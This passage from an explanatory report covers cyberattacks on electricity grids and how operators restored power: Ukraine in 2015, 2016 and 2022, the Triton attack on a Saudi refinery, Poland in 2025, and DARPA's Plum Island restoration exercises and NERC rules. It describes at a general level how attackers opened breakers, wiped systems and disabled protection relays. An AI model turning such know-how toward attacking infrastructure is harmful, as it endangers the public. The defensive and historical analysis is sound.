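Progress on restart tests, joint exercises and independent communications is harder to confirm. A three-year testing cycle starting when the panel published its report would end in March 2029, so some units might not have a realistic test until almost four years after the blackout.

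## The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid and the manual restoration

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and sabotaged the computers and communications that staff needed to restore it. Staff still restored power within about six hours by driving to substations and closing breakers by hand. The engineers who restarted the Spanish and Portuguese grids in 2025 had to cope with faulty equipment and failed telephones, but not with an attacker.

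Most of the public evidence comes from two American documents. E-ISAC, the centre through which North American utilities share information about threats, wrote *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) with SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. ICS-CERT, the US government team that handled attacks on industrial control systems, issued the alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) after visiting Ukraine with other agencies and interviewing staff at six organisations. The team could not check the technical evidence independently, but the interviews and documents supported one another. The SANS specialists saw some of the technical data but had no recordings of network traffic during the attack.

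### How the attackers cut the power

The three companies, Kyivoblenergo, Prykarpattyaoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo, distribute electricity in different regions. The attackers had been inside their networks for more than six months, according to E-ISAC. At about 3:30 pm they began opening breakers through the companies' control systems, and struck all three within 30 minutes. Some dispatchers lost the use of their keyboards and mice and watched on their screens as the attackers opened breakers.

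E-ISAC concluded that the attackers caused the blackout by operating the control systems directly, and that the malware blamed in early news coverage only helped them get in or slowed the recovery. This agrees with SANS Institute's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, a January 2016 blog post whose author had seen many SCADA systems fail without any customer losing power. Something has to open the breakers to cut power, and in Ukraine the attackers did so by sending the same commands a dispatcher would have sent.

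Ukraine's government soon blamed Russian security services for the attack. The US government attributed it to Russian state hackers in 2021, in an update to the public version of CISA's alert, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

### How many substations and customers

Published figures for the size of the attack differ, mainly because some cover one company and others cover all three. Kyivoblenergo told its customers that it had lost 30 substations (7 at 110 kV and 23 at 35 kV) and that 80,000 customers had no power. The figure of 225,000 covers all three companies. A customer here is a household or business, so the number of people affected was larger.

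E-ISAC reported at least 27 affected substations across the three companies but suspected that the total was higher. It must have been if Kyivoblenergo alone lost 30. The most credible total is from ICS-CERT, which learned from its interviews that the attackers had operated breakers at more than 50 substations. That leaves at least 21 for the other two companies. Some later accounts mix figures for one company with totals for all three. Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, an article from an industrial cybersecurity company, pairs the three companies' 225,000 customers with Kyivoblenergo's 30 substations.

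### What the attackers did to slow the recovery

Opening the breakers was enough to cut the power, but the attackers also targeted the means of restoring it.

| What the attackers did | What the staff lost |
|---|---|
| Changed the passwords of important systems | Access to those systems during the recovery |
| Wiped workstations and servers at all three companies | The control room's view of the grid and its remote control, as well as some office systems |
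| Disabled communication devices at some substations | The link that carried commands from the control room to the breakers |
| Scheduled backup power supplies to shut down | The internal telephone system at one company and the main data centre at another |
| Flooded a call centre with thousands of calls | Customers' reports of where the power was off, and some internal coordination |

These measures reinforced one another. Even if a technician rebuilt a wiped workstation within an hour, the dispatcher would still need a working password, and the command to close a breaker would stop at the disabled communication device in the substation. Neither the companies nor the manufacturer could repair those devices, so the companies had to replace them.

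The attackers also planned for the hours after the blackout began. Half an hour before they opened the first breaker, they set the backup power supply at one company's data centre to shut down several hours later. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes an important control centre that lost its backup power at 6 pm, leaving its staff unable to see what was happening on their network.

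Investigators disagree about the purpose of the telephone calls. A utility without SCADA can use customers' calls to work out which districts have lost power, so blocking those calls would hide the extent of the damage. E-ISAC first favoured that explanation but later thought the attackers more likely wanted to frustrate customers. ICS-CERT found that the attackers' calls had also disrupted coordination inside the company. It is unclear which company received them. Sobczak and Behr name Prykarpattyaoblenergo, while Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study for the US Department of Energy, names Kyivoblenergo. Both may be right, because E-ISAC refers to "at least one" company.

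The loss of internal telephones was probably the most serious threat to manual restoration. It cut one company off from its regional offices and substations, and a crew at a substation needs to know which breaker to close and when. But crews could still reach the breakers, and the attackers had not tampered with the controls on the breakers themselves.

### Closing the breakers by hand

When staff realised that someone else was controlling their systems, they took SCADA offline. This kept the attackers out, but it also left operators in the control rooms with little information about what was happening in the field. Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. Kyivoblenergo had restored power to all its customers by 6:56 pm, about three hours and twenty minutes after its first substations went off. Restoration took between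 three and six hours across the three companies.

Manual mode probably also protected the crews' work, since the attackers could not reopen a breaker that ignored remote commands. The attackers had also made further interference harder by disabling communication devices at substations, which could then no longer carry commands to the breakers from either dispatchers or attackers. The crews therefore did not have to keep returning to substations they had already restored.

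Kyivoblenergo lost 30 substations, the same number as the hypothetical grid used earlier to illustrate the recovery deadline, and restored them in three hours. If each substation took one crew-hour, as in that example, 10 crews leaving immediately could have finished in that time. If the crews had left an hour late, each could have restored only two substations, so the company would have needed 15 crews. In both cases, they would have finished well before an eight-hour substation battery ran out.

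### Why it worked

The crews had a much simpler task than a black start because the attackers struck the regional distribution networks, and the high-voltage grid that supplies them stayed live. Crews could reconnect customers by closing the right breakers, without having to start a power station, balance an island or synchronise two islands.

The equipment that carries power was also largely undamaged. Idaho National Laboratory found that the attackers had destroyed little except communication devices and hard drives. If they had destroyed a large transformer, closing the breaker beside it would not have restored power.

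The attackers may have held back. Vlad Styran, a Ukrainian security specialist whom Sobczak and Behr interviewed, thought the attack was a warning shot, because attackers who wanted to do serious harm would have chosen different targets. He was guessing at their motives, but if he was right, both the attackers' restraint and the defenders' skill contributed to the quick recovery.

E&E News reported that the substations had kept their Soviet-era manual controls, and IEEE Spectrum's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* attributes the blackout's short duration to the grid's relatively limited automation. E-ISAC nevertheless thought the companies' automation had made them attractive targets, because it let an attacker open breakers at many substations remotely. The companies had added remote control without removing the manual controls, and a utility with newer equipment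 could also keep manual controls.

The companies also had enough people to send. Suzanne Spaulding, then a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited the crews who "got in trucks and knew where to go". They also had some luck, because the attack came on a Wednesday afternoon in unusually mild weather. Temperatures were above 10 °C in much of the country, while the December average in Kyiv is about −2 °C. Snow could have delayed the crews, and severe cold would have made each hour without power more dangerous.

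Marty Edwards, who directed ICS-CERT, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a utility that can concentrate its people in one small region than for one spread over several states. If longer drives had raised the time a crew needed for each Kyivoblenergo substation from one hour to two and a half, 10 crews would have needed seven and a half hours instead of three.

Investigators most often attribute the quick recovery to the staff being used to working by hand. None of the three companies had a plan for losing control of its systems to an attacker, but ICS-CERT concluded that experience with manual operation had allowed them to recover quickly. Lee and Conway, who investigated the attack and co-wrote E-ISAC's analysis, still held this view in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, where they say the operators already knew what to do when lightning or a fault disabled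 equipment. Ukrainians had lived through years of electricity rationing after independence, and the mostly rural areas around two of the companies were used to power cuts.

The main evidence for this comes from interviews, and people who have just recovered from an attack may overestimate how much their own skill contributed. Later experience offers some support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid*, some observers credit skilled use of manual controls with part of Ukraine's resilience to later cyberattacks, along with good security practice, familiarity with Russian tactics and foreign help.

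All these advantages were present at once, so the Ukrainian case cannot show how much each one contributed. Even the most experienced crew could not have restored power that evening without hand controls and working transformers. The value of practice is harder to judge. Less experienced crews might have needed seven hours or two days, or they might have closed a breaker in the wrong order and caused a new fault. No study of this attack compares utilities with similar equipment and damage but different amounts of practice, which is what measuring the effect would require.

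### Months without remote control

Power returned long before the companies recovered their control systems. More than two months after the attack, the companies still could not operate their breakers remotely and had to run their substations by hand. The investigators Lee and Conway say the companies went without their automation for almost a year, and for this reason they object to calling the six-hour restoration a defensive success.

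Customers may notice little difference while a utility works this way, but the utility has less protection against the next fault. If a storm opens breakers at 12 substations, a dispatcher with SCADA can see at once which ones opened and may be able to close several within minutes. Without SCADA, the utility has to work out where the power is off and send a crew to each substation.

Manual operation also ties up staff. If a utility kept one person at each of 50 substations day and night, it would have to fill 150 eight-hour shifts a day, or 1,050 a week. At five shifts per person per week, that takes 210 people, not counting cover for illness and holidays. A utility might staff the substations for one evening by calling in repair crews and engineers, but keeping them there for months would take them away from maintenance and repairs.

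Before switching the old systems back on, the companies had to know whether the attackers were still inside. Michael Assante, who co-wrote E-ISAC's analysis, asked how any utility could be sure that no other malware was hiding in its substations. In January 2016, Ukrainian energy companies received a new round of malicious emails that appeared to come from the national grid company, but no further blackout followed.

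E-ISAC's advice on rebuilding control systems draws on how operators protect and restart a grid. In a "cyber load shed", a utility disconnects the networks and devices it can do without, much as it would disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied. In a "cyber black start", it rebuilds its computers from scratch, using clean copies of software stored in advance. A cyber black start would have addressed one of the Ukrainian companies' biggest problems, but only if they also had spare communication devices for their substations.

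ICS-CERT advised operators to prepare for attackers using their control system against them. If SCADA merely fails, the power stays on and a dispatcher can wait for repairs, but an attacker using it may take another substation offline with every minute of delay. Staff therefore need authority to disconnect it quickly, even though they will then be unable to see the grid.

### The warning for more automated utilities

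The SANS post praised the Ukrainian crews but warned that a utility more dependent on automation might be unable to restore much of its network by hand. ICS-CERT made a similar point about the United States, where it judged that infrastructure generally relied more on automation.

Two hypothetical utilities each have 50 substations, each of which takes one crew an hour to restore by hand. The first utility still does much of its switching on site and has 20 crews, so it could finish in three hours. The second has automated its switching and kept only five crews, because one dispatcher can do the work of many field workers on an ordinary day. It would need 10 hours, by which time eight-hour batteries would be flat. This assumes that every breaker has a hand control and that the second utility's crews work as fast as the first's.

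SANS issued its warning within weeks of the attack, based on the judgement of people who knew the industry well. It had no case of a highly automated utility failing to recover from the same attack. Automation can also help recovery, for example by detecting intruders earlier or by letting a dispatcher restore many substations at once after the computers have been rebuilt. The warning is most convincing for a utility that has removed its manual controls or lost most of its field crews.

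Experts disagreed about what utilities should do. Assante and two colleagues had argued in 2015 for more people and simple, non-programmable backup controls on the most important parts of the grid. One of them recalled a worker called Fred who slept at his substation and changed settings when told to. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, told E&E News that pursuing manual control at the expense of cyberdefence would be "a step backward", and recommended better software and faster security updates instead. Utilities can do both, as long as one doesn't use up the money for the other. Kauffman reports in *The ‘MacGyver Project’* that American utilities have since begun planning to run without their digital systems.

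E-ISAC rated the attack's effect on the power system as low, because it reached a very small share of Ukraine's electricity customers and lasted only a few hours, but added that the companies themselves probably saw the impact as high or critical. After months of preparation, the attackers had caused a blackout that many of those affected would have compared with an ordinary power cut. The 2016 storm in South Australia cut off almost four times as many customers and brought down the state's whole grid.

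But the small scale also makes the restoration less reassuring. Crews had to visit about 50 substations in three regions and could reconnect them to a working national grid. An attack on 500 substations would require 10 times as many crew-hours, and one that also brought down the high-voltage grid would require a black start. Manual restoration might still work in either case, but the December 2015 restoration gives little idea of how long it would take.

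The attackers could also learn from the restoration. E-ISAC called them "co-adaptive" because they had adjusted their methods to each company's defences, and it expected them to change their approach again. In December 2016, attackers cut off power in Ukraine a second time, using malware that could open breakers itself.

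## Attacks on protection and recovery after 2015

The attackers of December 2015 opened breakers and then obstructed the people trying to close them. Later attackers also tried to disable the equipment that keeps a fault from wrecking a transformer or a refinery. If such an attack succeeds, crews can no longer assume that it is safe to restore power, and the damage may take longer to repair than any restoration plan allows for.

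### Kyiv, December 2016

At 11:53 pm on 17 December 2016, malware opened the breakers at Pivnichna, a transmission substation north of Kyiv run by the national grid company, Ukrenergo. Two distribution companies lost 144.9 MW and 58 MW of load, and a pumped-storage power station lost the power supply for its own equipment, according to UNIAN's *Serious power failure reported in Kyiv region over weekend, reasons named*. UNIAN later reported that the lost load was about a fifth of Kyiv's consumption at that hour.

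Ukrenergo's staff switched the equipment to manual mode and began restoring power about half an hour later. They finished within 75 minutes of the failure, the company's head said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016). In *The Subversive Trilemma*, a study of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine, Maschmeyer credits the quick recovery to lessons from the 2015 attack. Staff also had only one substation to restore, compared with more than 50 in 2015.

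Lee and Conway estimate that the malware could do in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015. But the short blackout it caused took longer to prepare. Maschmeyer counts 31 months of development, compared with 19 for the 2015 attack.

*New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) describes an explanation that the security company Dragos proposed in 2019. Dragos worked out the order of events from the malware's code and Ukrenergo's network logs. The attackers first opened the breakers. About an hour later they disabled the substation's computers, which left staff unable to monitor its digital systems. They then tried to disable four protection relays.

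Dragos concluded that the attackers expected engineers to rush to restore power by hand without knowing that the relays no longer worked. If a line or transformer then overloaded, the relays would not disconnect it. Manual switching had ended the 2015 blackout, but this time it could have destroyed equipment and injured staff.

The attempt failed because the malware sent its commands to the wrong addresses. The attackers had also meant to disrupt hundreds of control systems but reached far fewer, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*.

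### Whether the restoration was a trap

Investigators have become more confident that this malware caused the blackout. In August 2017, E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* rated the claim only "possibly true" (3 on a scale of 0 to 5) because Ukrenergo had not confirmed finding the malware on its systems. Dragos later obtained the company's logs from a government body that it did not name. In 2021 the US government added to CISA's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017) its assessment that Russian state hackers had used the malware against Ukrainian infrastructure.

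The attempted attack on the relays is also well supported, because it appears in both the code and Dragos's reconstruction. Its purpose is less certain, since Dragos inferred what it calls the "most-likely intention" from the sequence of events. That sequence is consistent with a trap, because relays have nothing to protect while the equipment is de-energized but are needed again when the power returns. Alternatively, the attackers may only have wanted to give the engineers four more devices to repair. In 2017, analysts also thought the whole attack could have been a test or a demonstration.

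The attackers may still have intended a trap, even though Ukrenergo began restoring power half an hour before they disabled the computers. Some of the substation was therefore probably live again before they turned to the relays. According to E-ISAC's review, the attack on the computers came even later, after 2:30 am, when power had been back for more than an hour, although the logs may have used a different clock. Attackers who had watched the 2015 restoration take three to six hours could have expected plenty of time, and Greenberg reports that the engineers may have been too quick for them.

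It is also unclear whether the trap would have worked. Disabling a relay leads to damage only if a fault or overload occurs while the relay is out of action and any backup relay also fails. Dragos acknowledged that it could not predict the result without knowing all of the substation's safeguards. Its warning of an outage lasting "months or longer" is therefore weak evidence of what the attackers could have achieved, although they may have hoped for such an outage.

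Even an unproven trap is a reason for crews to test the relays before they close a breaker. In the invented grid of 30 substations, however, an extra half hour of testing at each would increase the time five crews need from 6 hours to 9, and the batteries last only 8. A utility with few crews might have to choose between restoring some substations without testing and letting their batteries run out.

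### Triton and the safety system of a refinery

In 2017 attackers broke into the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) names the complex as the target. A safety system is separate from the computers that run the plant and shuts equipment down when it detects dangerous conditions, much as a protection relay does on a grid. Dark Reading reported that the system at Petro Rabigh monitored burners and sulphur recovery, and that a malfunction could have led to explosions and a release of toxic gas.

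At 7:43 pm on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the complex. Engineers in the control room had seen nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant, according to E&E News. Investigators later found malware, now called Triton, in the safety equipment.

Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* says the attackers may have caused the shutdown by accident while exploring the system for later use. If so, they revealed their presence before they could do anything worse. Lee and Conway say the malware was built with "lethal intent", but as with the Kyiv attack, that is a judgement about the purpose of an attack that was never completed.

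Nobody was hurt, because the safety system stopped the plant while the attackers were tampering with it. A refinery's owner loses production when the plant shuts down, but a shutdown usually makes the plant safer. A grid operator faces a harder choice, because shutting down a grid cuts power to hospitals and water pumps.

Part of the plant had also shut down without explanation one Saturday in June, according to the podcast Malicious Life. American prosecutors say the attackers had first entered the company's network in May. If they caused the June shutdown too, staff restarted the plant with the attackers still in the network. An engineer who finds no mechanical fault after a shutdown therefore has to consider sabotage before restarting.

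### Ukraine in 2022

On 8 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian operators discovered a new version of the Kyiv malware, again designed to open breakers automatically. Salazar, Castro and colleagues describe it in *A Tale of Two Industroyers* as an attempt to cause a blackout and say that only the 2016 version is known to have succeeded. In 2022 the operators kept the power on by finding the malware, so they did not have to restore it.

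Both versions can in principle work without a live connection to the attacker. The Ukrainian companies shut the attackers out in 2015 by taking SCADA offline, but malware already inside a substation could keep sending commands after the substation's network was cut off, and could repeat them faster than an operator could respond. Switching a breaker to manual mode should still protect the breaker, as it probably did in 2015.

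Russia was also attacking Ukraine with conventional weapons. Alvaro Cardenas, who co-wrote the study, told UC Santa Cruz (2024) that physical and cyber attacks reinforce each other, and that his team had since learned of a further attack on the grid. Combined attacks make manual restoration particularly difficult. If shelling closes the road to a substation, a utility might still restore it remotely, but not if malware has also disabled remote control.

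### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and two combined heat and power plants. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer security incidents, published its account of most of the attacks in January 2026 and of the attack on the second plant that August.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged equipment in the unstaffed substations that connect each site to the grid. The network companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* concludes that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. But if a network company had needed to reduce a farm's output quickly that day, it would have had to reach someone on site.

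In two cases the attackers also left protection relays unable to restart. The Kyiv attackers had tried something similar nine years earlier and failed. CERT Polska does not say that anyone set a trap for restoration crews in Poland, and there was no blackout to recover from. But a site that keeps generating without one of its relays is less protected against the next fault.

Many of the devices still had their factory-set passwords, which made the attack easier. But when the attackers' automation failed against one device, it did not go on to the next ones in that part of the network.

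The larger heat and power plant supplies nearly 500,000 customers. Attackers stole information about it over several months and then tried to erase data across its network, but its security software detected and blocked the attempt. A minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. That is about the number of customers this one plant supplies, so his warning does not contradict CERT Polska's finding about the national grid.

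The attackers got further at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At about 7 am they stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and a water treatment system, and set passwords to keep the operators from restarting them. They also changed network equipment settings to slow the recovery. From about 7:30, staff reset the controllers to their factory settings and loaded backup copies of the control programs. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

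The staff did not know they were under attack and assumed that engineers from a contractor doing maintenance at the time had made a mistake. The attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10, so they were present for more than two and a half hours while staff repaired what they had done. CERT Polska's account includes no second shutdown, but nothing in the recovery would have stopped the attackers from trying one.

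Resetting the controllers also erased their logs, which investigators later needed. Staff were right to put heating first in that weather, but the loss of the logs contributed to the length of the investigation, which took more than three months. Until it was finished, staff could not be sure how the attackers had got in or whether they could return the same way. Where a spare controller is available, staff could install it and keep the original as evidence.

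Investigators have not agreed on who was responsible. The Record reports that the attacks disclosed in January were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026. According to the encyclopedia article *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*, the security companies ESET and Dragos had blamed Sandworm, the group Maschmeyer holds responsible for the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016.

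### When damage becomes permanent

In Ukraine and Poland, the attackers mostly destroyed data and control devices, which a utility can reload or replace. In the meantime, it can often run the equipment by hand.

| What the operator loses | How service returns | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Power, because attackers opened breakers | Staff close them by hand | 75 minutes in Kyiv in 2016, up to six hours in 2015 |
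| The programs in a plant's controllers | Staff reload backup copies | A short outage at the smaller Polish plant |
| Control computers and communication devices | Crews run substations by hand until replacements are working | Almost a year for the Ukrainian companies attacked in 2015 |
| A large transformer | The utility installs a spare or orders a new one | Months or years without a spare |

Commands alone can also destroy heavy machinery. In the 2007 Aurora test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending digital commands to its protection relay, though they had chosen the machine and no one was trying to stop them. Greenberg notes that in a real attack, the American and Israeli malware Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Damaging a grid widely would be harder. Maschmeyer quotes Dragos's view that the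 technique in the Kyiv malware would be "very difficult to do at scale".

Losing large transformers would be especially serious for a grid. The National Academies estimate that replacing the largest ones takes months or years. Manufacturers usually build each one to order for particular voltages and a particular site, and moving it can require special vehicles and a planned route. Large generators are also slow to replace.

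Whether such a loss lasts weeks or years depends largely on spares. Suppose a region has 12 large transformers of the same design and needs 9 of them to meet its winter peak. It keeps 2 spares, which take a month to install, and a new transformer takes two years to arrive. If 3 are destroyed, the remaining 9 can just meet the peak, and the spares bring the total to 11 within a month. If 6 are destroyed, the region has only 8 after installing its spares, so it may have to ration electricity at winter peaks until new ones arrive. A third spare would end that shortage after a month.

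Transformers rarely break down together, so a utility that plans for ordinary failures might reasonably decide that two spares are enough. But an attacker can try to damage several at once, especially if every site has the same weakness. Lee and Conway warn that infrastructure is becoming more uniform, which makes it cheaper to run but lets one attack tool work in many places. Utilities also need to store spares away from the transformers they would replace, or one fire could destroy both.

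An operator who detects tampering may be able to protect equipment by switching it off, as before a flood. Lee and Conway compare this to the power cuts that utilities order when a live line might start a wildfire. Suppose switching off a transformer would leave its customers without power for 6 hours, while losing it would mean 600 hours of power cuts over the next two years. Switching it off would then reduce the expected hours without power if the chance of otherwise losing it is above 1%.

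If operators switch equipment off at every sign of tampering, an attacker can cause blackouts just by leaving such signs. Operators therefore need a quick way to check whether their relays still work, preferably one that doesn't depend on the network the attacker has entered.

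## Rehearsing restoration without control systems

The Ukrainian crews who restored power by hand in 2015 had no plan for an attack on their control systems. American agencies have since tried to find out how other utilities would cope with one. Federal and industry staff asked eight organisations about their plans, and the Pentagon's research agency built a small grid and attacked it while engineers tried to restart it.

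### Plans for working without SCADA

For the 2017 review, staff from FERC and NERC asked the eight organisations about several kinds of failure. In the mildest, some substations stopped sending data to the control room. In a worse one, restoration started so late that batteries ran down at many substations and the control room lost their readings. Staff also asked about a complete failure of SCADA and a failure of the controls on a generator needed for the restart.

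Operators were confident of restoring power partly because their black-start generators could start, and crews could synchronise islands, without SCADA. If an attack disabled the controls of the generator holding an island's frequency steady, another generator would take over. If that generator failed too, operators would rely on the other islands in their plans.

Much of the extra work would be talking by telephone. If 30 substations each reported their readings every 15 minutes in a two-minute call, the control room would receive 240 minutes of calls an hour and need at least four people just to answer them. The substation staff would mostly work 12-hour shifts in buildings that often have no food, water or toilets.

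An attack might also change the order of restoration. If operators could not tell whether they had removed the cause of the attack, they might keep their islands separate for longer so that a second attack would black out only one of them. But a small island is less stable when demand changes suddenly, so keeping the islands separate makes ordinary faults more dangerous.

Most of the eight had trained their operators to work without SCADA on a normal day but had never included its loss in a restoration drill, so their confidence rested largely on untested plans. The few that had held such drills by 2016 saw a need for security escorts for crews and refresher training for staff who do not usually read substation meters. They also improved their reporting forms after people had practised filling them in. One company used its drills to teach local crews that the transmission control room directs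 them in a black start, whereas after a storm they usually answer to their own control centre. FERC recommended that all organisations responsible for restoration practise it without SCADA.

### The test grid on Plum Island

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested restoration physically. Its RADICS programme (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems) developed tools for restarting a grid during a cyberattack. The goal was to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*. Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid* puts the programme's cost at $118 million over five years.

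DARPA held seven exercises between 2017 and October 2020, five of them on Plum Island, a government-owned island off Long Island, New York. According to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), researchers from the University of Illinois built the test grid from miniature substations that worked like real ones. The substations sat in trailers and had 40 or 50 breakers in total, according to CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*. Live 13.2 kV lines connected them into a "crank path", in which a small generator restarts one utility, which then supplies power to the next.

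The best-documented exercise involved more than 100 people from 1 to 7 November 2018. *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) describes a scenario in which parts of the American grid had been dead for a month and the backup batteries were flat. Two fictional utilities had to restart, and the Energy Secretary had ordered one of them to keep a disused laboratory, Building 257, supplied no matter what. Fan-driven inflatable figures above the building showed when it had power.

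The utility first restored Building 257 by sending people to throw switches, as the Ukrainian crews had done at their substations. It then had to keep the power on while a "red team" of specialists played the attackers. On the sixth day the organisers released malware that erased data, and participants had to rebuild many of their network settings. Newman (2018) reports that another attack tripped the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations at once.

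By the end of the seventh day the operators had restored power to Building 257, although one utility was still down, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018). This matched the programme's seven-day goal but does not show that a real restoration would take a week. The red team had prepared about ten days of attacks for a seven-day exercise and used harder ones whenever the defenders did well. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, wanted to find the limits of the tools, so the operators were almost certain to finish with little time to spare.

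The exercises are better evidence of how an attacker can undo a restoration. In one, participants were cheering the return of power when the grid went down again. Brian Lynn, a trainer at the American grid operator PJM who advised DARPA, told Bloomberg Businessweek it was like "repairing the damage from the hurricane while it's still on top of you". Defenders learned to clear each substation of malware before connecting it to the others.

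### Finding out which readings to trust

Operators know when they have lost SCADA, but they may not notice when it shows false readings. Weiss gave the example of a dead substation that appears on the screen as live, so nobody tries to restore it. On Plum Island, the red team made closed breakers look open. In a simpler trick, it turned down the brightness of a device's screen, and crews wasted time on equipment they thought was dead.

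The most useful defence was a second measurement that did not pass through the system under attack. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, which represents small American utilities, tested a sensor system called GridState. Craig Miller, the association's chief scientist, explains in T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020) that the system detects the command to operate a breaker, then measures whether there is voltage on the line beyond it. It alerts an operator, who asks the SCADA operator whether the command was genuine. If it was not, a technician goes to the substation, switches the breaker to local control and sets it by hand.

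This check works well when power comes from only one direction, as it does on a crank path. If SCADA shows the breaker open but the line beyond it is live, the breaker must be closed. On a grid with many connections, the line might instead be getting power from its other end or from solar panels along it. If both sides of the breaker are dead, a crew cannot tell its position from voltage and would have to inspect the breaker or measure it another way.

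Other tools relied on physical signs that are hard to fake remotely. One sensor picked up a grid controller's radio emissions and compared them with those it gave off when running its normal software. DARPA reported that the sensor was not rugged or reliable enough in its first exercise but was sending useful warnings by the last one. Researchers also had a balloon that could detect the hum of live equipment from 500 feet up, but rain kept it on the ground when reporters visited in 2018.

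In 2018 researchers also lost a whole day investigating a suspected attack that turned out to be an ordinary quirk of the grid. Treating every odd reading as sabotage can waste as much time as trusting a false one. Independent measurements helped with both problems, and CyberScoop reports that clear readings of the power flow restored participants' confidence in the grid.

Miller writes that GridState gave the necessary picture of the grid in every exercise, but his association built the tool. Weiss, describing the tools as a whole, said that some did not work as planned and others worked but presented their results in a form that operators could not easily use. Utility staff and security specialists also had to learn to work together. One shift operator at first told the "cyber nerds" to keep their hands off, but the two groups were working closely by the end.

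The people restarting a grid need telephone and data networks, which themselves need electricity. In *Talking After Lights Out*, Janak, Chee and colleagues (2021) describe the emergency network they built for the exercises. It gives each substation a small computer in a weatherproof case. The computers find one another over radio, fibre or any other available link, and carry voice, text and SCADA traffic. Staff connect a substation's equipment only after inspecting it, and each utility has a separate part of the network.

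The team ran only laboratory tests of a device meant to shield healthy equipment from infected neighbours and of the method for generating the network's settings automatically. Participants replaced the network's chat feature with an application they already knew.

### What the exercises simplified

Plum Island is about three miles long, and its test grid was tiny. That matters especially for malware, because each extra substation is another chance to miss some. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of overlooking malware at each substation, independently of the others. The chance of having overlooked it somewhere is

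1 − 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of substations. With seven substations it is 30%. With 50, about as many as the attackers reached in Ukraine in 2015, it is 92%. A cleaning procedure that usually succeeds on a test grid could therefore almost always fail on a regional one.

The electrical problems were also milder than on a large grid. Short lines at 13.2 kV do not raise the voltage as long transmission lines do, and the fans in a few inflatable figures do not draw the surge of power that thousands of heaters draw after being off for hours. The exercises could not show whether a team fighting off an attack would also manage the voltage rise and power surges of a large grid.

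The tools' designers were also close enough to arrive by ferry within an hour or two when needed. In a national blackout, a few specialists would have to travel between many sites, and Defense One suggests the wait could be days or more. Participants also slept in Long Island hotels that presumably had electricity.

DARPA removed some of these advantages over time. Roehrs (2020) reports in *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* that by the sixth exercise the grid had three utilities that had to combine their power. In the seventh, volunteers from utilities and the National Guard operated the tools rather than the researchers.

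The Department of Energy now runs attacks on the island's test grid in an exercise series called Liberty Eclipse. The first full-scale exercise was in 2022, according to Idaho National Laboratory. *Does practice make perfect?* (2024), a presentation from the same laboratory, explains that a separate grid is needed because few operators would allow simulated attacks on their live systems. The red team and the participants discuss the attacks as they run, according to the Department of Energy's *Liberty Eclipse*. These discussions make the exercise better training but a weaker test of whether defenders would find an intruder unaided.

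### What the rules require

Few utilities have been to Plum Island, so most rely on the drills and tests that regulators require. Under EOP-005-3, a NERC standard that took effect in 2019, the companies that run transmission grids must check at least every five years that their restoration plans would work, using simulation, testing or analysis of real events. They must also have each black-start unit tested at least every three calendar years to show that it can start without outside power and energise a busbar, the conductor that links equipment at a station.

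That test does not have to extend to the next station, so a unit could pass it and still fail in a blackout, as the Quarantine power station did in South Australia.

The standard also requires annual restoration training for control room operators. Field staff whose restoration tasks differ from their normal work must get at least two hours of training every two years. The operators' training must cover building a path from the black-start unit and synchronising islands, but it need not cover working without SCADA. A companion standard, EOP-006-3, requires the coordinators who oversee large regions to hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year. A utility can meet these requirements without practising what the 2017 review recommended.

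Great Britain also sets a deadline for restoring power, which the North American standards do not. By the end of 2026, the grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all demand within five days. Planners have to judge mainly from models whether this is achievable, although the Redhouse trial physically tested one method.

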